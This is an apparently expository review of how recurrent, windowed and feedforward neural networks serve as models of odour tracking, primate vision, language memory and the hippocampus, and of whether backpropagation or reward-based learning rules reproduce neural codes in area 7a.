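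Recurrent agents do not always beat windowed ones under this training method. Weights & Biases' *PPO vs RecurrentPPO (aka PPO LSTM) on environments with masked velocity* compares the two on standard control problems, some of which hide velocity. Agents that received a stack of past inputs were usually at least as good as recurrent agents and trained faster, though differences remained on two of the problems. The training settings had been tuned for the non-recurrent version, which may have biased the result. In many such problems, an agent can work out speed from two successive positions, so a short window contains most of what it needs, but tracking a plume in changing wind seems to require more.

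The last difference is in which runs the researchers kept. Performance varied notably between training runs. The researchers ranked the 14 agents of each architecture by their successes on the test attempts, then reported the results of the best five on those same attempts. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best 5 of 14 average about one standard deviation above the mean of all 14. If two architectures both averaged 120 successes out of 240, but one had a standard deviation of 10 between runs and the other 30, their best five would average about 130 and 150 respectively, and the more variable architecture would look better.

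Picking the best runs can show what an architecture can do when training goes well, but all 14 runs are needed to support a claim that one architecture is typically better than another.

### A tighter control

A stricter version of the experiment would extend the windows to at least 50 steps, and ideally past 100 to cover the slowest patterns in the recurrent agents. Both kinds of agent would train for the same number of steps, each on the schedule that suits it. The experiment would also adjust the width of the controls' layers to keep the number of weights similar, and report the results of every run on fresh test attempts.

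Even then, a control with a very long window might fail only because it is hard to train. With a window of 100 steps, it would receive 300 numbers at a time, most of them irrelevant.

Researchers could avoid this problem by shortening the recurrent network's memory instead of lengthening the control's. At every step, they would clear the hidden state and rerun the network on only the last k inputs. This is equivalent to a feedforward network with k layers that share their weights, as Rumelhart and colleagues described. The recurrent layer has 4,288 weights for any k, so memory length can change without changing the architecture. The network would have to be trained under this restriction, since one trained without a memory limit might fail merely because it had learned to rely on earlier inputs.

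The results would distinguish between two explanations that the published comparison does not separate. If the restricted network does no better than an ordinary control at 12 steps but improves steadily as k grows, the recurrent agents' advantage came from remembering more. If the restricted network is already well ahead at 12 steps, something else about the recurrent design helps. Perhaps it helps to apply the same weights at every time step, because the network then doesn't have to learn separately what an odour reading means at each position in the window.

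Neither result would show that an insect uses recurrent connections to remember odours, because a nervous system can keep time in other ways. Singh and colleagues cite work on olfactory receptor neurons that fire in bursts. Many animals have these neurons, whose activity carries information about the time since the last odour encounter. If an insect gets this information from its sensory cells, the circuits downstream may need less memory than the artificial agents did.

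### From the task to the insect

Like real plumes, the simulated ones are intermittent and change rapidly in concentration. But they are two-dimensional, and they don't reproduce the fine threads of odour in real plumes or how the length and frequency of whiffs change with distance from the source. An insect might therefore need more or less memory than the agents did.

The agents' lack of spikes barely weakens a claim about what information the task requires, because a spiking agent would encounter the same odour and wind. Their lack of a realistic body could matter more, because an insect with two antennae can compare the odour at two points. This might tell it something about direction that an agent with one sensor has to work out from memory.

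Singh and colleagues' boldest prediction about real insects is that they will follow a plume's centreline more visibly in wind that changes direction. The researchers base this on the behaviour of their recurrent agents. They compared each agent's course with the current wind direction and the centreline of the nearby plume, which are the same in constant wind. After a single 45-degree turn of the wind, all five agents flew on average along the centreline, at about 45 degrees to the wind.

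This prediction is useful because earlier work mostly left out wind that changes direction. A 2015 model had insects surging upwind when close to the centreline, and a 2018 study found no support for it, but both dealt with constant wind. An experiment with a turning wind could separate the two directions.

The evidence from the agents is weaker than the agreement among all five suggests. The analysis included only the parts of successful attempts in which the agent was closely tracking the plume. An agent that stays near a band of odour and eventually reaches its end must travel along the band on average, however it steers. It might turn back each time the odour fades, without computing a centreline. Applying the same analysis to the fixed-memory controls would help. If a network with a two-step memory also follows the centreline when it succeeds, the pattern probably comes from the geometry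 of the plume and is little evidence about recurrent memory.

The agents mostly fly at full speed or very slowly, whereas real insects use a wide range of speeds. After a long time without odour, the agents spiral, while flying insects typically make gradually widening casts. Both sets of movements can find a lost plume, so training could produce either. The resemblance between agents and insects in surging and casting is therefore only modest evidence about the circuits behind those movements.

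### Other ways to give an agent memory

Engineers would like robots to trace gas leaks and hazardous fumes, so there are many algorithms for odour search besides neural networks. *Olfactory search* (Celani and Panizon, 2024) reviews these algorithms. Several have a memory that a researcher can read directly, and they show that the question of how much memory the task needs has more than one meaning.

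Some agents can find the source of an odour with no memory of the odour. *I2Bot*, a simulator of insect navigation, includes an ant-like robot that turns upwind whenever the odour exceeds a threshold and otherwise rotates at random on the spot. The robot reaches the source in a turbulent plume. This is a demonstration rather than a measured comparison, but it shows that a sophisticated search with a long memory isn't always necessary.

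Infotaxis, at the other extreme, is an algorithm that keeps a map of the probability that the source is at each location in the search area. It updates the map after every reading, including readings of no odour, and chooses the movement with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty. The map summarises all the readings since the search began, but the agent has to store the whole map and needs a model of how odour spreads.

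**Finite-state controllers.** A finite-state controller has a small set of memory states and is always in one of them. At each step it takes its current memory state m and observation y, and produces a movement a and a new memory state m′:

(m, y) → (a, m′)

Verano's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Navigating Complex Environments with Finite-State Controllers*, describes how the best search strategy changes as the number of states grows. With one state, the agent can only react to what it currently senses. With two, it surges after detecting odour and otherwise wanders randomly, tending to drift backwards. With three, it surges and then casts, as moths do. Four states allow richer sequences of the same components.

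A controller with three states stores at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, which is far less than 12 steps of wind and odour readings, but it can keep them indefinitely. If it leaves a state with a probability of 5% at each step, for example, it stays there for 20 steps on average and can use the state as a rough timer. Verano found that the memory states came to work both as a clock and as a crude map. The success of these controllers suggests that an agent may need to keep information for a long time without needing to keep much of it. A fixed window is poorly suited to testing this, because lengthening it requires storing more.

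It is also easier to imagine an insect's brain holding a few states than an exact list of readings. The researchers' method for finding the best controllers is less realistic, since it relied on knowing the wind direction and the likelihood of detecting odour at each location. The researchers told Phillips (2023), in *From Moths to Olfactory Search Models*, that optimising the controllers takes a long time and that tasks outside their simplified environment may be hard to solve. They hoped to go from three or four states to 10 or 100 and see whether the states form a chain, a branching structure or a tangle. The result could let neuroscientists predict a circuit's structure from its function.

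Rando, James and colleagues (2025), in *Q-learning with temporal memory to navigate turbulence*, built agents that respond to a summary of the recent past. At each step, the agent calculates the fraction of the last T steps in which it detected odour and how strong the odour was when present. The researchers divided the fraction into three ranges and the strength into five, which gives 15 states, plus an empty state for when the agent detected nothing in all T steps.

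The agent learns a table that estimates the total future reward for each combination of state and movement. It can move upwind, downwind or to either side, so the 15 states need only 60 entries. In the empty state it follows a separate recovery rule, which at first was to retrace its last T steps and then wander at random. The odour came from detailed simulations of turbulent flow, and the agent knew the average wind direction.

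| Memory T, in steps | Agents that reached the source | Shortest possible time ÷ actual time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 95% | 0.50 |
| 50 | 94% | 0.38 |

The best memory length was about 20 steps. An agent with a very short memory mistakes gaps inside the plume for its edge. An agent with a very long memory carries on after leaving the plume as if it were still inside, because its memory still contains old odour. The best length should therefore be close to the typical gap within the plume. The average gap was about 10 steps, but gaps varied enormously, so the agreement is rough.

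The best memory length also depended on how the agent found the plume again after losing it. When Rando and colleagues replaced the retracing rule with random wandering alone, the optimum fell from 20 steps to 3. Wandering takes so long to recover the plume that the agent does better if it notices the loss quickly. The optimal memory length therefore depends on both the agent and its task, so a value measured in one agent can't be applied to an insect that recovers the plume differently.

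In the plume-tracking study, by contrast, longer windows helped or made no clear difference. This may be partly because no window was longer than half a second, but the two kinds of window also work differently. A fixed-memory network receives its past readings as an ordered list and can learn to ignore the old ones, so with ideal training a longer window should never make it worse. The table-based agent receives only averages, in which a whiff from 40 steps ago counts as much as one from the last step. Its window length determines how quickly it forgets, and forgetting is useful when the agent has left the plume.

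Rando and colleagues found two ways to improve on a fixed length. The first set the window to the length of the most recent gap, which did nearly as well as the best fixed window without anyone having to choose it in advance. The second let the agent learn its own recovery. They split the empty state into 50 states according to how long the agent had been in it, which in effect gave it a clock. The agent learned to continue upwind for a few steps and then cast from side to side, and it outperformed agents with hand-written recovery rules. In the most intermittent of six simulated environments, which was not used in training, 91% of these agents found the source.

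This resembles the role that time since the last odour played in the recurrent agents. The researchers found that quantity in the recurrent agents' hidden state after training, whereas they built the clock into the other agent. Because such different agents benefit from a similar quantity, the two results together are better evidence that the task rewards tracking it than either result alone.

Insects also respond to odours from the recent past. Rando and colleagues cite experiments in which a single detection triggers an upwind surge lasting several seconds, and others in which the timing of earlier encounters affects how walking flies steer. When flying insects lose a plume, they wait before casting, and the reason isn't known. If insects adjust their memory as the adaptive agents do, those that have recently had long gaps between detections should wait longer. Experimenters could test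 this by delivering controlled sequences of odour in virtual reality, or by activating the sensory cells directly with light.

Direct comparisons between the agents are still difficult. Rando and colleagues note that the recurrent agents trained on odour that was less sparse than in real turbulence, although Singh and colleagues tested theirs on sparser plumes afterwards. The table-based agents move between squares on a grid, while the recurrent agents fly freely and make 25 decisions a second, so 20 steps do not last the same amount of time in both studies. Ranking these forms of memory would require training all the agents on the same plumes, with the same sensors and movements.

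## Feedforward and recurrent models of vision and language

Naming the object in a photograph doesn't take memory, unlike tracking an odour, and feedforward networks have long been the standard models of the ventral visual stream. But neurons in the stream connect in loops within each area, and most connections between areas run in both directions. It is hard to test whether a model of vision also needs loops, because a recurrent network that runs for a limited time has a feedforward equivalent, as Rumelhart and colleagues showed.

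### Unrolling a recurrent network

Take a recurrent layer that looks at a still image x. It starts with no activity and updates three times. Leaving out the biases:

h(1) = f(W_x x)

h(2) = f(W_h h(1) + W_x x)

h(3) = f(W_h h(2) + W_x x)

These lines can describe either one layer at three moments or three layers at one moment. In the three-layer network, the first layer feeds the second through W_h, the second feeds the third through an identical copy of W_h, and all three receive the image. Both networks do the same arithmetic and give the same answer.

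The recurrent network and the three-layer stack differ after the third step. Suppose the layer has a single unit, W_x is 1, W_h is 0.5, and f leaves positive numbers unchanged. For an input of 1, the activity in both is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75. The stack stops there because it has no fourth layer, but the recurrent network can continue to 1.875 and gradually approach 2.

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, applied this equivalence to residual networks, or ResNets. These are very deep feedforward networks in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the layer before:

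h(t) = h(t−1) + K(h(t−1))

If every layer of a ResNet applies the same correction K, the network is equivalent to a recurrent network that applies K once per time step. ResNets have had as many as 1,202 layers, while the ventral stream has about half a dozen areas. Recurrence could explain this difference, since a few areas that each run several times could do the work of a much deeper network.

Liao and Poggio tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Making the layers share their weights reduced accuracy only slightly, although it removed a large share of the adjustable parameters. One recurrent network with shared weights was more accurate than ResNets whose layers each had their own. However, these networks rescale their activity using averages taken from the training images, and performance generally fell when every time step used the same averages.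 Liao and Poggio therefore calculated separate averages for each step, so their network has to keep track of which step it is on, and it isn't obvious how a brain area would do that.

The equivalent networks still differ in several ways that matter for comparisons with brains, including the number of weights. With 64 units, W_h contains 4,096 weights however long the network runs. A ten-layer stack with separate weights for each layer would need nine such sets, or 36,864 weights. In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) argue that this saving is a good reason for brains to use loops, since neurons and their connections take up space and use energy. For them, a realistic model has to fit inside the animal's head and finish in the time the animal has. Some recurrent networks still meet this standard when unrolled, but others become stacks far too deep for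 any brain, which makes the stacks less plausible than the recurrent networks they are mathematically equivalent to.

A recurrent network can also vary how long it computes before answering. Liao and Poggio trained one network to answer after ten steps, and it still performed well when they read out its answer somewhat earlier or later. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe another that stops once it is confident enough, which makes it quick on easy images and slow on hard ones. Adjusting its confidence threshold let this one network roughly match the accuracy of three feedforward networks while using the same average amount of computation as each, so its advantage was flexibility rather than higher accuracy.

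The last difference, timing, is the one that brain recordings can detect. The successive stages of a calculation appear in the same units at different moments in a recurrent network, but in different units in a feedforward stack. If the activity in one brain area moves through several stages while the image stays still, that suggests loops. It doesn't prove them, because real neurons take time to respond even in a circuit with no loops, as van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out. Two studies from 2019 tried to get around this problem.

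### Images that take a monkey longer

Kar et al. (2019) set out to disprove the hypothesis that primates can recognise objects at a glance without recurrent processing. They chose the images for the experiment using AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network already known to predict some of the activity in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last area of the ventral stream.

Researchers showed two monkeys and 88 people 1,320 images, each for a tenth of a second. After each image, the viewer picked which of two objects it had shown. The researchers tested AlexNet on the same choices by training simple classifiers on its second-to-last layer. They measured performance with d′, which is zero for guessing and rises as the choices get more reliable. On 266 "challenge" images, the monkeys' d′ was at least 1.5 higher than AlexNet's. On 149 "control" images, their scores differed by no more than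 0.4. Looking through the images, the researchers saw no property that distinguished the two groups.

They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. For every 10-millisecond window, they trained a linear decoder to identify the object from the activity, and noted when its accuracy on each image first matched the monkeys'. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images.

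Several simpler explanations failed to account for the 30-millisecond delay. IT's responses to the two groups of images began within a fraction of a millisecond of each other. The delay was still about 24 milliseconds after the researchers equalised contrast and other simple image properties, and about 28 milliseconds when the monkeys viewed the images without a task.

Because AlexNet has no loops, its failures were more useful here than its successes. They helped the researchers identify images for which the brain seemed to do extra processing. AlexNet's activity predicted about 44% of the explainable variation in IT between 90 and 110 milliseconds after the image appeared, but less than 20% later on, when the solutions to many challenge images emerged. The further AlexNet fell short of the monkeys on an image, the later the solution tended to emerge in IT (a rank correlation of 0.44). This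 shortfall predicted the timing better than object size, clutter or whether something hid part of the object.

AlexNet is shallow as well as loop-free, so either property could explain why it predicted late IT responses less well. Kar et al. therefore tested feedforward networks with more than 20 layers. These predicted the late responses better than AlexNet did, by 5.8 percentage points on average, and failed on fewer images. They still failed on images that IT solved especially late. A small recurrent network called CORnet also improved the late predictions. Its later passes fitted late responses better than its first passes did, while its first passes fitted early responses better.

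Given the unrolling equivalence, it is unsurprising that extra layers helped. AlexNet's failure shows that it performs too few successive transformations, but not whether a brain gets the missing ones from loops or from more layers. The argument for loops has to come from facts about the brain. The delay occurs in an area that is already active, and the ventral stream doesn't have twenty further areas. Kar et al. estimate that neighbouring stages are 10 to 15 milliseconds apart, so 30 milliseconds leaves time for at least two more stages of processing. The extra signals could circulate within IT, return from earlier visual areas or arrive from areas further on, such as the prefrontal cortex. The recordings don't distinguish between these possibilities.

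Kar et al. also followed each image with a scrambled pattern, or mask, which many researchers think disrupts recurrent signals but spares the first feedforward sweep. The mask impaired performance more on challenge images when the exposure was short. With a 67-millisecond exposure, performance on the two groups of images differed by 0.81 in d′, but with 267 milliseconds the difference was gone. This is the expected pattern if challenge images depend on later processing, assuming the mask does disrupt recurrent signals and spare the first sweep.

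### Following human vision over time

Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, studied the same question in people. They showed 92 images to 15 volunteers and recorded their brain activity with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which tracks the brain's magnetic fields from one millisecond to the next.

The researchers studied three regions, each a group of visual areas, and measured how differently each region responded to every pair of images. The measurements for all 4,186 pairs of the 92 images describe the distinctions a region is making at one moment, and a series of these descriptions shows how the distinctions change. The difference between animate and inanimate things peaked at about 160 milliseconds in the highest region and at about 260 milliseconds in the intermediate region, an order that is hard to explain if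 signals travel only forwards.

The researchers then trained networks both to classify the images and to reproduce the changing distinctions in all three brain regions, so the networks were not purely task-trained. They used 141,000 other images from the same categories for training and the original 92 for testing.

An ordinary feedforward network gives one fixed response to a still image, so as a control it would have done worse in any comparison of how responses change over time. Kietzmann and colleagues therefore gave each unit in the control a connection to itself, which let its activity build up gradually, as a real neuron's does. This makes the control slightly recurrent, but its units still couldn't signal to their neighbours or to earlier layers. The researchers also enlarged the control's image filters so that both kinds of network had about the same number of weights.

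The table gives the correlation between networks and brains in how the average difference between images rose and fell over time.

| Visual region | Feedforward control with gradual responses | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Intermediate | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| High-level | 0.47 | 0.97 |

The recurrent networks also did better when the researchers compared individual pairs of images at each moment, which is a stricter test than comparing averages, since an average can match even when a network separates the wrong images. The recurrent networks classified about 74% of new images correctly, against about 64% for the controls. Weakening the sideways or backward connections in a trained recurrent network made it worse at classifying images and at matching the brain data. This shows that the network relied on those connections, but not that people do.

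This comparison is much fairer than one with an off-the-shelf feedforward network, and the high-level result is striking. But it doesn't fully support the word "required" in the title. The two kinds of network had similar numbers of layers and weights, but a signal that goes round a loop passes through more transformations than one that goes straight through. A deeper feedforward control with gradual responses might have closed some of the gap, as deeper networks did for Kar et al. Because the networks learned from the MEG data, the study shows which architectures can follow the brain's responses, but not whether training on object recognition alone would lead a recurrent network to produce similar ones.

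### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Since then, the evidence for recurrence in the brain has grown, while the evidence that recurrent networks make better models has become more mixed.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* combined masking with two kinds of human brain recordings, one precise in time and the other in space. Recurrent activity affected early visual cortex first and then a higher object-selective area, where it shifted the response from features of medium complexity towards more complex ones.

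Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, studied the period that researchers usually treat as a single forward sweep. They recorded from several visual areas at once in two monkeys that viewed 1,000 images from 100 categories. At two times, activity in V4, an intermediate area, helped to predict later activity in IT beyond what IT's own past could predict. V4 activity at 46 milliseconds predicted IT activity at 74, and V4 activity at about 80 predicted IT activity at about 120. The first set of predictions resembled the early layers of a ResNet, and the second resembled the late layers.

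A decoder that used IT activity averaged over the usual period identified the correct category 24.6% of the time. A small recurrent decoder that received 20 successive snapshots of that activity reached 42.5%. The recurrent decoder's greater complexity can't explain the improvement, because the same decoder reached only 25.4% on the averaged activity. Scrambling the order of the snapshots in training reduced its accuracy to 30%.

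The time course of IT activity contains a lot of information that averaging over time discards. Other brain areas may or may not use that information, and a recurrent decoder's success doesn't imply that recurrent connections in the brain produced the time course. Anthes and colleagues think such connections are the likely source, but note that their analysis of signals between areas is correlational.

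Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, recorded from 131 sites in inferior temporal (IT) cortex while two monkeys watched 300-millisecond videos. Feedforward networks that processed the videos frame by frame predicted the early responses fairly well but the late ones much less well. Recurrent networks did no better than feedforward ones. Networks trained on video predicted the late responses modestly better.

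The researchers then replaced the objects with random dots that moved in the same way, which preserved the motion but removed shape and texture. A decoder trained on IT responses to the natural videos could still identify the direction of motion. Decoders trained on the networks' activity could not, and even those for the video networks fell to chance. Adding loops to a network evidently doesn't guarantee that it learns what IT computes. Dunnhofer and colleagues suggest that models need different training goals as well as different architectures.

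*Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* (Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino, 2025) compared 15 networks with human behaviour on images that had been cluttered, scrambled or partly hidden. Masking made people less accurate on the harder images but not measurably on the easier ones, which suggests that people used recurrent processing to recognise the harder ones. If recurrence in a model works as it does in people, recurrent networks should have had an advantage on those images.

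Networks with more weights were more accurate, and recurrence made no significant difference once the researchers took size into account. VGG16, a large feedforward network, performed best. Size also predicted how well a network agreed with people about which kinds of image were hard.

Maniquet and colleagues counted how often people and networks mistook each category for each of the others. Among the nine recurrent networks, the larger ones made less human-like mistakes (a correlation of −0.84), but there was no such trend among the feedforward networks.

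Fifteen networks are a small sample, and most came from two families, so the result may reflect how those families implement loops. Maniquet and colleagues also examined each network's answer at a single time step, which leaves out the timing that recurrent models are best suited to explain. They acknowledge that measuring size in weights hides one benefit of recurrence, since a loop adds computation without adding units. Even so, the result is a reason to avoid the common assumption that adding loops will make a network behave more like a brain because brains are recurrent.

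### Memory for language

The standard models of vision have less recurrence than the brain. Transformer language models also have a far more exact memory than any person.

A model with a 3,000-word context window can access every word of 20 minutes of speech at once, if the speaker says about 150 words a minute. The model generates text one piece at a time, but it keeps a separate record of every earlier piece in the window, so the amount it stores grows with the text, unlike a recurrent network's hidden state.

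People seem to process language quite differently from language models. Lyu, Marslen-Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Finding structure during incremental speech comprehension*, describe listeners as fitting each new word into a structured interpretation as it arrives. *Lexical semantic content, not syntactic structure, is the main contributor*, a study of how well language models predict brain scans, notes that people do not retain a detailed record of the earlier wording. Giving a model the same preceding text that the volunteers heard might improve its match to their brain scans, because context affects how both interpret a sentence. But it might also worsen the match, because the model and the volunteers store that text differently.

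One way to find out is to vary the window, as Singh and colleagues did with their odour-tracking controls, and measure how well each version predicts brain activity. *Conversational content is organized across multiple timescales in the brain* did this for people in conversation. Averaged over the cortex, prediction was best with contexts of intermediate length and worse with shorter or longer ones.

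The decline at long windows has at least three possible explanations. The recorded activity may not depend on distant words at all. It may depend only on their gist, which an exact record represents badly. Or the linear mapping from model to brain may work less well on the activity that long contexts produce. Averaging across regions could also hide large differences in the window length that suits each one best.

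The first two explanations lead to different predictions about a model that combines a short window with a running summary of everything before it. The summary should add nothing if distant words don't matter, but if their gist matters, it should improve predictions where a longer window does not, especially in brain regions that follow a story over minutes. The summary also resembles a hidden state, because new text updates a compact record instead of being added to a growing list. A fair test must give both models access to the same stretch of text, since the model with the summary might otherwise do better only because it covers more of the story.

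### A transformer as a model of the hippocampus

Part of the transformer is closely related to an existing model of the hippocampus, even though the transformer's exact record of the past looks like an implausible form of memory. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021) worked out the connection in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*.

The part in question is called self-attention. Each item in the window produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To update the current item, the network compares its query q with the key k of every available item and adds up the values v, giving more weight to the items whose keys match best:

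y = Σ w_i v_i, where w_i is proportional to exp(q · k_i)

The weights w_i add up to 1, and the exponential makes the best matches stand out.

The hippocampal model is the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, or TEM. It learns to predict what an animal will see next as it moves. Suppose the animal sees a cat, then goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then goes west, it should expect the cat, even though it has never made that move, because the four steps form a closed loop. TEM therefore has to represent the structure of space as well as what the animal has seen.

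It has two parts for this. A recurrent network keeps track of location by updating it with every movement. A separate memory binds each location to what was there, by multiplying every element of one by every element of the other, which gives a long list of numbers p. TEM stores each p by changing connection strengths with a Hebbian rule:

M = Σ pᵢᵀpᵢ

To recall something, it sends a query q through those connections. If we take a single step of recall and ignore the curve that the units apply to their inputs, the result is

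qM = Σ (q · pᵢ) pᵢ

The left side describes a set of synapses acting on a pattern of activity, while the right side describes a list of memories, each weighted by its similarity to the query, which is self-attention without the exponential. For example, let the memories be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the query (1, 0). The similarities are 1 and 0.6, so adding the weighted memories gives 1 × (1, 0) + 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.36, 0.48). The matrix M has rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64), and multiplying it by the query gives the same answer.

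This removes one of the objections to a transformer's memory. A fixed set of synapses could do the same calculation, so the brain wouldn't need to keep a list of past events and search through it. In Marr's terms, the list and the synapses are two implementations of one algorithm. The drawback is interference between memories. In the example, the query matched the first memory perfectly, but the result includes some of the second.

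The exponential reduces this interference, but it breaks the simple equivalence because the network has to compare the query with each memory separately. Whittington and colleagues adopt an earlier proposal for how neurons might do this, with one group of cells for the features and another for the memories. Each memory cell responds to a particular stored event. In their simulations, the memory cells were active only in certain places, like the place cells of the hippocampus. The drawback is that the number of cells has to grow with the number of memories.

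The transformer also needed three changes before it matched TEM. Its queries and keys could depend only on position, and its values only on what the animal saw. It could attend only to past inputs. It also had to compute each position from the previous position and the latest movement, whereas standard transformers label the items in order. After training, the learned position representations resembled the activity of grid cells, which fire when an animal is at regularly spaced locations.

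The third change matters most to whether a transformer is biologically plausible, because updating each position from the previous one is recurrence. The network that maps onto the hippocampal model is therefore a hybrid that uses a recurrent network to track position and attention to retrieve memories. The result doesn't extend to a standard language model, which uses fixed position labels.

Whittington and colleagues base their comparison of transformers with brains on the mathematical relation between a transformer and a model that neuroscientists had built to explain the hippocampus, rather than on the grid-like activity. Their argument can therefore be no stronger than the evidence for that model. When the simulated animal moved to a new environment, the memory cells rearranged their preferred places at random, whereas real place cells tend to move to places consistent with the firing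 of grid cells. Whittington and colleagues suggest that a second group of hippocampal cells could account for this difference.

*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) extends the comparison to transformers in general, but describes the analogy as functional, not anatomical. The analogy is hardest to apply to language. People with severe damage to the hippocampus can still talk and understand speech, so whatever corresponds to attention in conversation is probably elsewhere in the brain. Whittington and colleagues propose that short-term memory cells in the cortex might fill this role, and that grammar might take the place of spatial position, but they offer both as ideas for future work.

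## Changing the learning rule while keeping the task

Most networks that have been compared with brains learned by backpropagation, whether or not their connections formed loops. If brains can't learn that way, a resemblance between such a network and a brain might be an accident. One way to test this is to train a network on the same task with a different learning rule and see whether the resemblance remains.

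### Why neuroscientists doubt backpropagation

Backpropagation calculates an error for every hidden unit. For hidden unit j, it is

δ_j = f′(a_j) Σ_i w_ij δ_i

Here a_j is the total input to hidden unit j, f′ is the slope of the unit's activation function at that input, w_ij is the weight from unit j to unit i in the next layer, and δ_i is unit i's error. For a simple output unit, the error is the target minus the actual output. The weight from input k to hidden unit j changes in proportion to δ_j x_k.

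Suppose a hidden unit excites one output with a weight of 2 and inhibits another with a weight of −1. The two outputs are too low by 0.5 and 0.3, and the slope is 1. The hidden unit's error is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, so the unit should have been more active. If the first weight were −2 and the output errors were the same, the hidden unit's error would be −1.3, and the unit should have been less active. The right change to a synapse therefore depends on synapses further along.

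This creates the weight transport problem. Neurons send signals along their axons in one direction, so the errors need separate connections to travel back. The formula requires each of these connections to be as strong as the matching forward connection. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026) write in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* that two distant areas would have to share information about their synapses. The areas would have to keep sharing it, because learning keeps changing the forward weights.

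Even with perfect feedback weights, the error still has to reach the synapse. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) require a plausible rule to use only the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects, and possibly a neuromodulator, a chemical that reaches many cells at once. In the product δ_j x_k, only the activity x_k is available at the synapse, not the error δ_j.

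Backpropagation also poses a timing problem. A computer runs the network forwards, stores the activity of every unit, and then sends the errors backwards while the stored activities stay fixed. If a neuron received its error as ordinary input, its firing would change, and so would the quantities that the learning rule needs. The brain would have to alternate between two modes or keep activity and error signals apart. Recurrent networks make this harder because the errors have to travel back through a stored history of hidden states.

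These objections all concern how a network learns its weights. They don't show that the finished weights are unlike a brain's, since a more realistic learning rule might produce similar ones.

### A network model of area 7a

When a person's eyes move, the image of a lamp moves across the retina although the lamp stays still. To reach for the lamp, the brain has to combine two positions:

position relative to the head = position on the retina + position of the eyes

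People and monkeys with damage to the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, have trouble reaching for things they can see. *The role of the posterior parietal cortex in coordinate transformations* (Andersen and Zipser, 1988) describes recordings from area 7a, part of this region, in monkeys. The monkeys looked in nine directions while a light flashed at the same place on the retina each time.

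Many neurons responded to a particular patch of the retina, but how strongly they responded depended on where the monkey was looking. The firing rate A was roughly a product:

A = G(eye position) × W(retinal position)

The factor G is called a gain field. It was often close to a tilted plane, so a neuron might respond more strongly the further left the monkey looked. None of the neurons signalled position relative to the head independently of where the eyes pointed. That information was available only from the combined activity of many cells.

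Andersen and Zipser then trained a feedforward network to do the addition. It had a 10-by-10 grid of retinal units, four units for eye position, a single hidden layer, and output units for position relative to the head. Backpropagation adjusted the weights until the outputs were accurate. Although the training specified only the output, the hidden units developed the same kind of code as the neurons, each responding to a fixed patch of the retina with a strength that depended on eye position.

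The network in Zipser's (1989) *The Back Propagation Technique For Modeling Cortical Computation* used one of two output formats. Either each output unit's activity rose or fell steadily with position, or each unit responded most strongly to one location.

| Type of gain field | Area 7a neurons | Network, steady outputs | Network, preferred locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planar, for the total response | 80% | 100% | 100% |
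| Planar or steadily changing, for the response to the light alone | 55% | 78% | 36% |

The model does match the recordings, but only loosely, and part of the match depends on a choice of output format that wasn't based on the recordings. The model failed to reproduce the peaked gain fields found in 22% of the neurons, though Andersen and Zipser suggest that those cells may not take part in this calculation.

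Some of the resemblance may not come from learning. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, and the activity of the eye-position units changes linearly as the eyes turn. For a fixed spot of light, the hidden unit's total input plotted against eye position is therefore a plane whatever its weights, including the random ones it starts with. The unit's output curve bends the plane but doesn't change which way it slopes. (A version with curved eye-position signals gave indistinguishable results, so the signals needn't be exactly linear.) Zipser also notes that three of the most complex receptive fields in his comparison with the neurons came from untrained hidden units. An untrained network would have been a useful control for the gain fields too.

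Zipser took the match as a sign that the brain might use some procedure analogous to backpropagation, not as evidence that it uses backpropagation itself. Andersen and Zipser proposed making the model more brain-like, for example with Hebbian learning, to see whether the same code would appear.

### Training the model with rewards

Mazzoni, Andersen and Jordan (1991), in *A more biologically plausible learning rule for neural networks*, tried a rule based on reward. *AR-P learning applied to a network model of cortical area 7a*, a conference paper by the same researchers, explains how it works. They kept the task and the three-layer design, but made the hidden and output units random. Unit i fires (x_i = 1) with probability p_i and otherwise stays silent (x_i = 0). After each attempt, every unit receives the same number r, which runs from 0 for the worst error to 1 for a perfect answer. The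 main part of the rule is

Δw_ij = ρ r (x_i − p_i) x_j

where ρ sets the size of the step and x_j is the input from unit j. A second and much smaller term encourages the opposite response when r is low.

Apart from r, everything in this formula is available at the synapse. The rule works because of what happens on average. Say that r averages r₁ when the unit fires and r₀ when it stays silent. The unit fires with probability p, in which case (x − p) is 1 − p. It stays silent with probability 1 − p, in which case (x − p) is −p. The average change is therefore

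ρ p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀) x_j

A unit's effect on the outcome is positive if its firing tends to improve the answer and negative if it tends to make the answer worse. Randomly varying each unit's activity reveals this effect without any information about the weights later in the network.

With the reward rule, the network learned the task to any accuracy the researchers wanted. Learning was much noisier than with backpropagation but took a comparable time. In about 200 simulations, training got stuck on a poor solution about 5% of the time with backpropagation and less than 1% with the reward rule. The hidden units again had large receptive fields and mostly planar gain fields, and Mazzoni and colleagues judged them about as similar to the neurons as the earlier model's units were. The two rules produced different individual weights, but for a given training pattern, a set of weights learned with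 one rule could be used in a network built for the other with no appreciable loss of accuracy.

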